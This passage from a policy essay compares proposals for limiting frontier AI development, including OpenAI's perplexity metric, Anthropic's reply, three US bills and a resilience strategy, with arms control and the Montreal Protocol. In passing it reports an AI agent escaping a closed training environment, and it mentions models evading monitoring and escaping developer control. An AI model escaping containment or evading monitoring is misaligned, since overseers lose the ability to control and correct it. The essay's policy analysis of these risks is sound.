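| A line that both sides can recognise | Tonnes of named chemicals | Numbers and locations of interceptors and radars | None agreed |
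| Means of checking | Trade records and air samples | Satellites | Mostly what companies choose to disclose |
| Cost of breaking it | Loss of trade | The other side builds a defence too | None agreed between countries |

The middle two conditions look hardest to meet for AI. Anyone can sample the air for CFCs, and a radar as large as the one near Krasnoyarsk cannot be hidden indoors. A satellite can photograph a data centre but not the software running in it, so Vaynman and Volpe expect arms control for AI to need inspections that governments will not accept. AI also has no equivalent of a CFC substitute, because no company can yet sell its full benefit without the risk. A refrigerator with a new coolant still keeps food cold, but a less capable AI system does less for its users.

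### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

Late in 2026, two leading AI companies began discussing publicly where a limit might be set. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that companies should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He published OpenAI's own figures, even though competitors can use them to see how far the company has progressed.

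A language model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next piece of text. If it gives probability p to the piece that actually comes next, its loss on that piece is −ln p. The model's loss is the average of this over a large body of text, and its perplexity is e raised to that power. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one in ten has a loss of 2.3 and a perplexity of 10. If it improves to one in five, the loss falls to 1.6 and the perplexity to 5. Companies calculate this after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text.

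On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call for continuing to build smarter AI while preserving humanity's control over its own future. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

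OpenAI argues for shared rules on the grounds that careful companies fall behind without them. It says that in September it paused training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment.

The proposal would change every developer's incentives only if they all joined, and so far it gives them little reason to. Constantin notes that it does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. That leaves three of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's four conditions unresolved. Publishing the figures was more useful, because no limit can work until companies measure the same thing, and Anthropic released its own figures within two weeks.

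### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the idea and offered to work on shared measures. He thought the main thing to avoid was recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI) without human oversight. He considered loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit, which a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), sets out.

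Loss doesn't measure anything a model learns after pretraining. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks such as solving problems and writing code. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, but Anthropic scores their general capability at 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

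Kaplan also thinks companies could evade the limit with almost no downside by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as capable. A limit on pretraining would also push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce AI that acts against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds, citing Anthropic's post, that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways of training.

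The superpowers did much the same in the 1970s when they froze the number of launchers but added warheads. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov used models that anyone can download to estimate how much progress would escape the limit in this way. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best open models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If that held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would stretch a year's progress to almost two years at most. Ivanov doubts that it would, since companies that could no longer improve pretraining would try harder elsewhere.

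Perplexity is also hard to compare across companies, as Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out, because their models divide text into pieces differently and train on different data. Suppose one model treats a word as a single piece and gives it a probability of one in nine, while another splits the word in two and gives each half a probability of one in three. Both give the whole word the same probability, but their perplexities are 9 and 3. Companies could correct for this by calculating loss per letter, but they would still have to agree on a secret set of texts that none of them had trained on.

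Alongside loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to what people fear, but they are harder for an outsider to check, and the last would depend heavily on a company's account of its own work. Because loss is a single number but misses so much, a workable limit may need to combine it with the others.

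### Three bills before Congress

A national law can impose the penalties that a voluntary agreement lacks. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before the US Congress. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
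|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff placed inside companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards, before a company uses a model internally or releases it |
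| Limits on the pace of development | Not described | Not described | The regulator could require them |

The first version of the FRONTIER Act, from July, scaled its requirements to the developer's size and was meant to replace a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised version and the other two bills leave stronger state laws in place. Because the revised version sets no binding standards, it would change incentives mainly by exposing a careless company to bad publicity and the threat of a block.

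The MONITOR Act would do more, because no company could gain by releasing a model before the approval process was finished. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Schiff argued that the law should require independent monitors inside every AI company. The structural argument for legislation is that a monitor accepted by only one company slows down only that company. However, a rule about releases leaves a gap, because a developer could keep its best model to itself and use it to build the next one.

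The SAFE AI Act covers internal use as well. Its sponsors outlined the plan on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This would work rather like the corrective tax in the ten-user model, except that the company would pay after the harm instead of before it. The draft would also let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast capabilities grow or what goes into developing a model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. It is the only one of the three that addresses the race.

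The bill's weakness is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, those measures would begin in September 2028. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors of all three bills will have to introduce them again.

The White House has already given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, without a new law. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Companies may find it easier to plan around a statute than around a policy that the next president can drop.

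All three bills would change the incentives of every leading developer in the United States at once, but they cannot bind a company that neither builds nor sells its models there.

### Objections to common rules

Critics of an agreement worry most about the countries outside it. Bush gave those countries as his reason for leaving the ABM Treaty. With AI, a government that limits its own companies may hand the lead to another country. Members of the Montreal Protocol dealt with outsiders by refusing to trade with them, but customs officers cannot stop people from downloading a model. Chips are easier to count and control, but the controls are imperfect. In December 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the alleged diversion of its chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. A domestic law still has some value if it removes the pressure that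 American companies put on one another, but that value depends on how far behind other countries are.

Rules can also protect established companies. If compliance costs $50 million a year, a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.25% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $100 million would spend half. This is an argument for scaling duties to company size, as the first FRONTIER Act did. A cap on capability instead stops the leader first and lets its rivals catch up.

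Companies may also try to shape the rules. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays a Politico report that Anthropic had shown lawmakers a confidential draft bill, which the company confirmed. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. The draft would override some state laws and let companies pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. A threshold that requires imminent danger would seldom cover structural risks, which tend to build up slowly and through many companies at once.

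An agreement can work even when it serves an industry's interests. DuPont had a head start on CFC substitutes and stood to profit from a ban, which probably made the Montreal Protocol easier to adopt. But a rule that suits a company may not reduce the harm, so someone other than the company should choose the threshold.

A limit on a technology also delays its benefits. Altman and Brockman mention new treatments for disease and better defence against cyberattacks, and a year's delay in a treatment leads to deaths even if nobody can identify the patients. The Montreal Protocol dealt with this problem by exempting essential uses, so asthma patients kept their CFC inhalers for years after manufacturers had removed CFCs from spray cans. An exemption is harder to write for a general-purpose model, because the same model that searches for medicines might also help to automate AI research.

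The last objection is that these measures could concentrate power and allow its abuse. Under the SAFE AI Act, government staff would work inside the companies with the most capable AI, and a cabinet member could halt a model by emergency order. A president might use that authority against a company that had displeased him, or the government might want the models for itself. OpenAI writes that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power", but its own proposal would restrict that competition. If a few companies agreed on how good their products may be, they would also resemble a cartel and might face an antitrust challenge. Courts, published test results and several independent evaluators would reduce the danger of abuse but slow the process.

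### Preparing for harm

Some researchers would put more effort into withstanding harm than into agreeing on how to prevent it. In 1987 newspapers reported that Donald Hodel, the US interior secretary, had suggested a similar approach to ozone depletion, with hats, sunscreen and dark glasses as an alternative to cutting CFCs. Critics answered that these would not protect crops or fish.

Jackson (2026) makes a much better case in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, an essay for the research organisation RAND. He starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another, because nobody can foresee how small failures will combine. Companies are now adding AI agents to many such systems. In a survey by the consultancy Deloitte, only one in five firms already using AI said it had a mature way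 of governing autonomous agents. Jackson therefore expects harmful AI incidents to become a normal consequence of using the technology, though he expects most to be far less severe than a catastrophe.

A country should then aim for the largest net benefit after losses from those incidents. Suppose two countries each gain 100 a year from advanced AI. One starts two years earlier but loses 40 a year to incidents, while the other loses only 20. Eight years after the first country started, each has a net gain of 480, and from then on the second is ahead. Jackson argues that a country that lost the race to develop advanced AI could later pull ahead with even a modest advantage in managing risk. He would build this advantage at every level from households to the national government, and draws on civil defence and the preparations against terrorism after September 2001.

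This approach has an advantage over a treaty because nobody has to wait for anyone else to act. A hospital that can still treat patients when its software fails is better off whatever other hospitals do. If governments came to believe Jackson's argument, they would also have less reason to race, because arriving first would be worth less. Schelling favoured missiles that could survive an attack, and these calmed both sides in a similar way without any agreement.

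But each organisation has reason to protect itself only against its own losses. Jackson compares AI incidents to fires, and a camper who carries a bucket of water may still leave a campfire burning and endanger the forest. Rules are therefore still needed to make campers put out their fires. People who feel well protected may also take more risks, as Stafford and colleagues found with safety research. And resilience works only for harms from which a society can recover. Jackson's middle scenarios assume that it can, so they offer little help to someone who fears a nuclear war or a permanent loss of control over AI.
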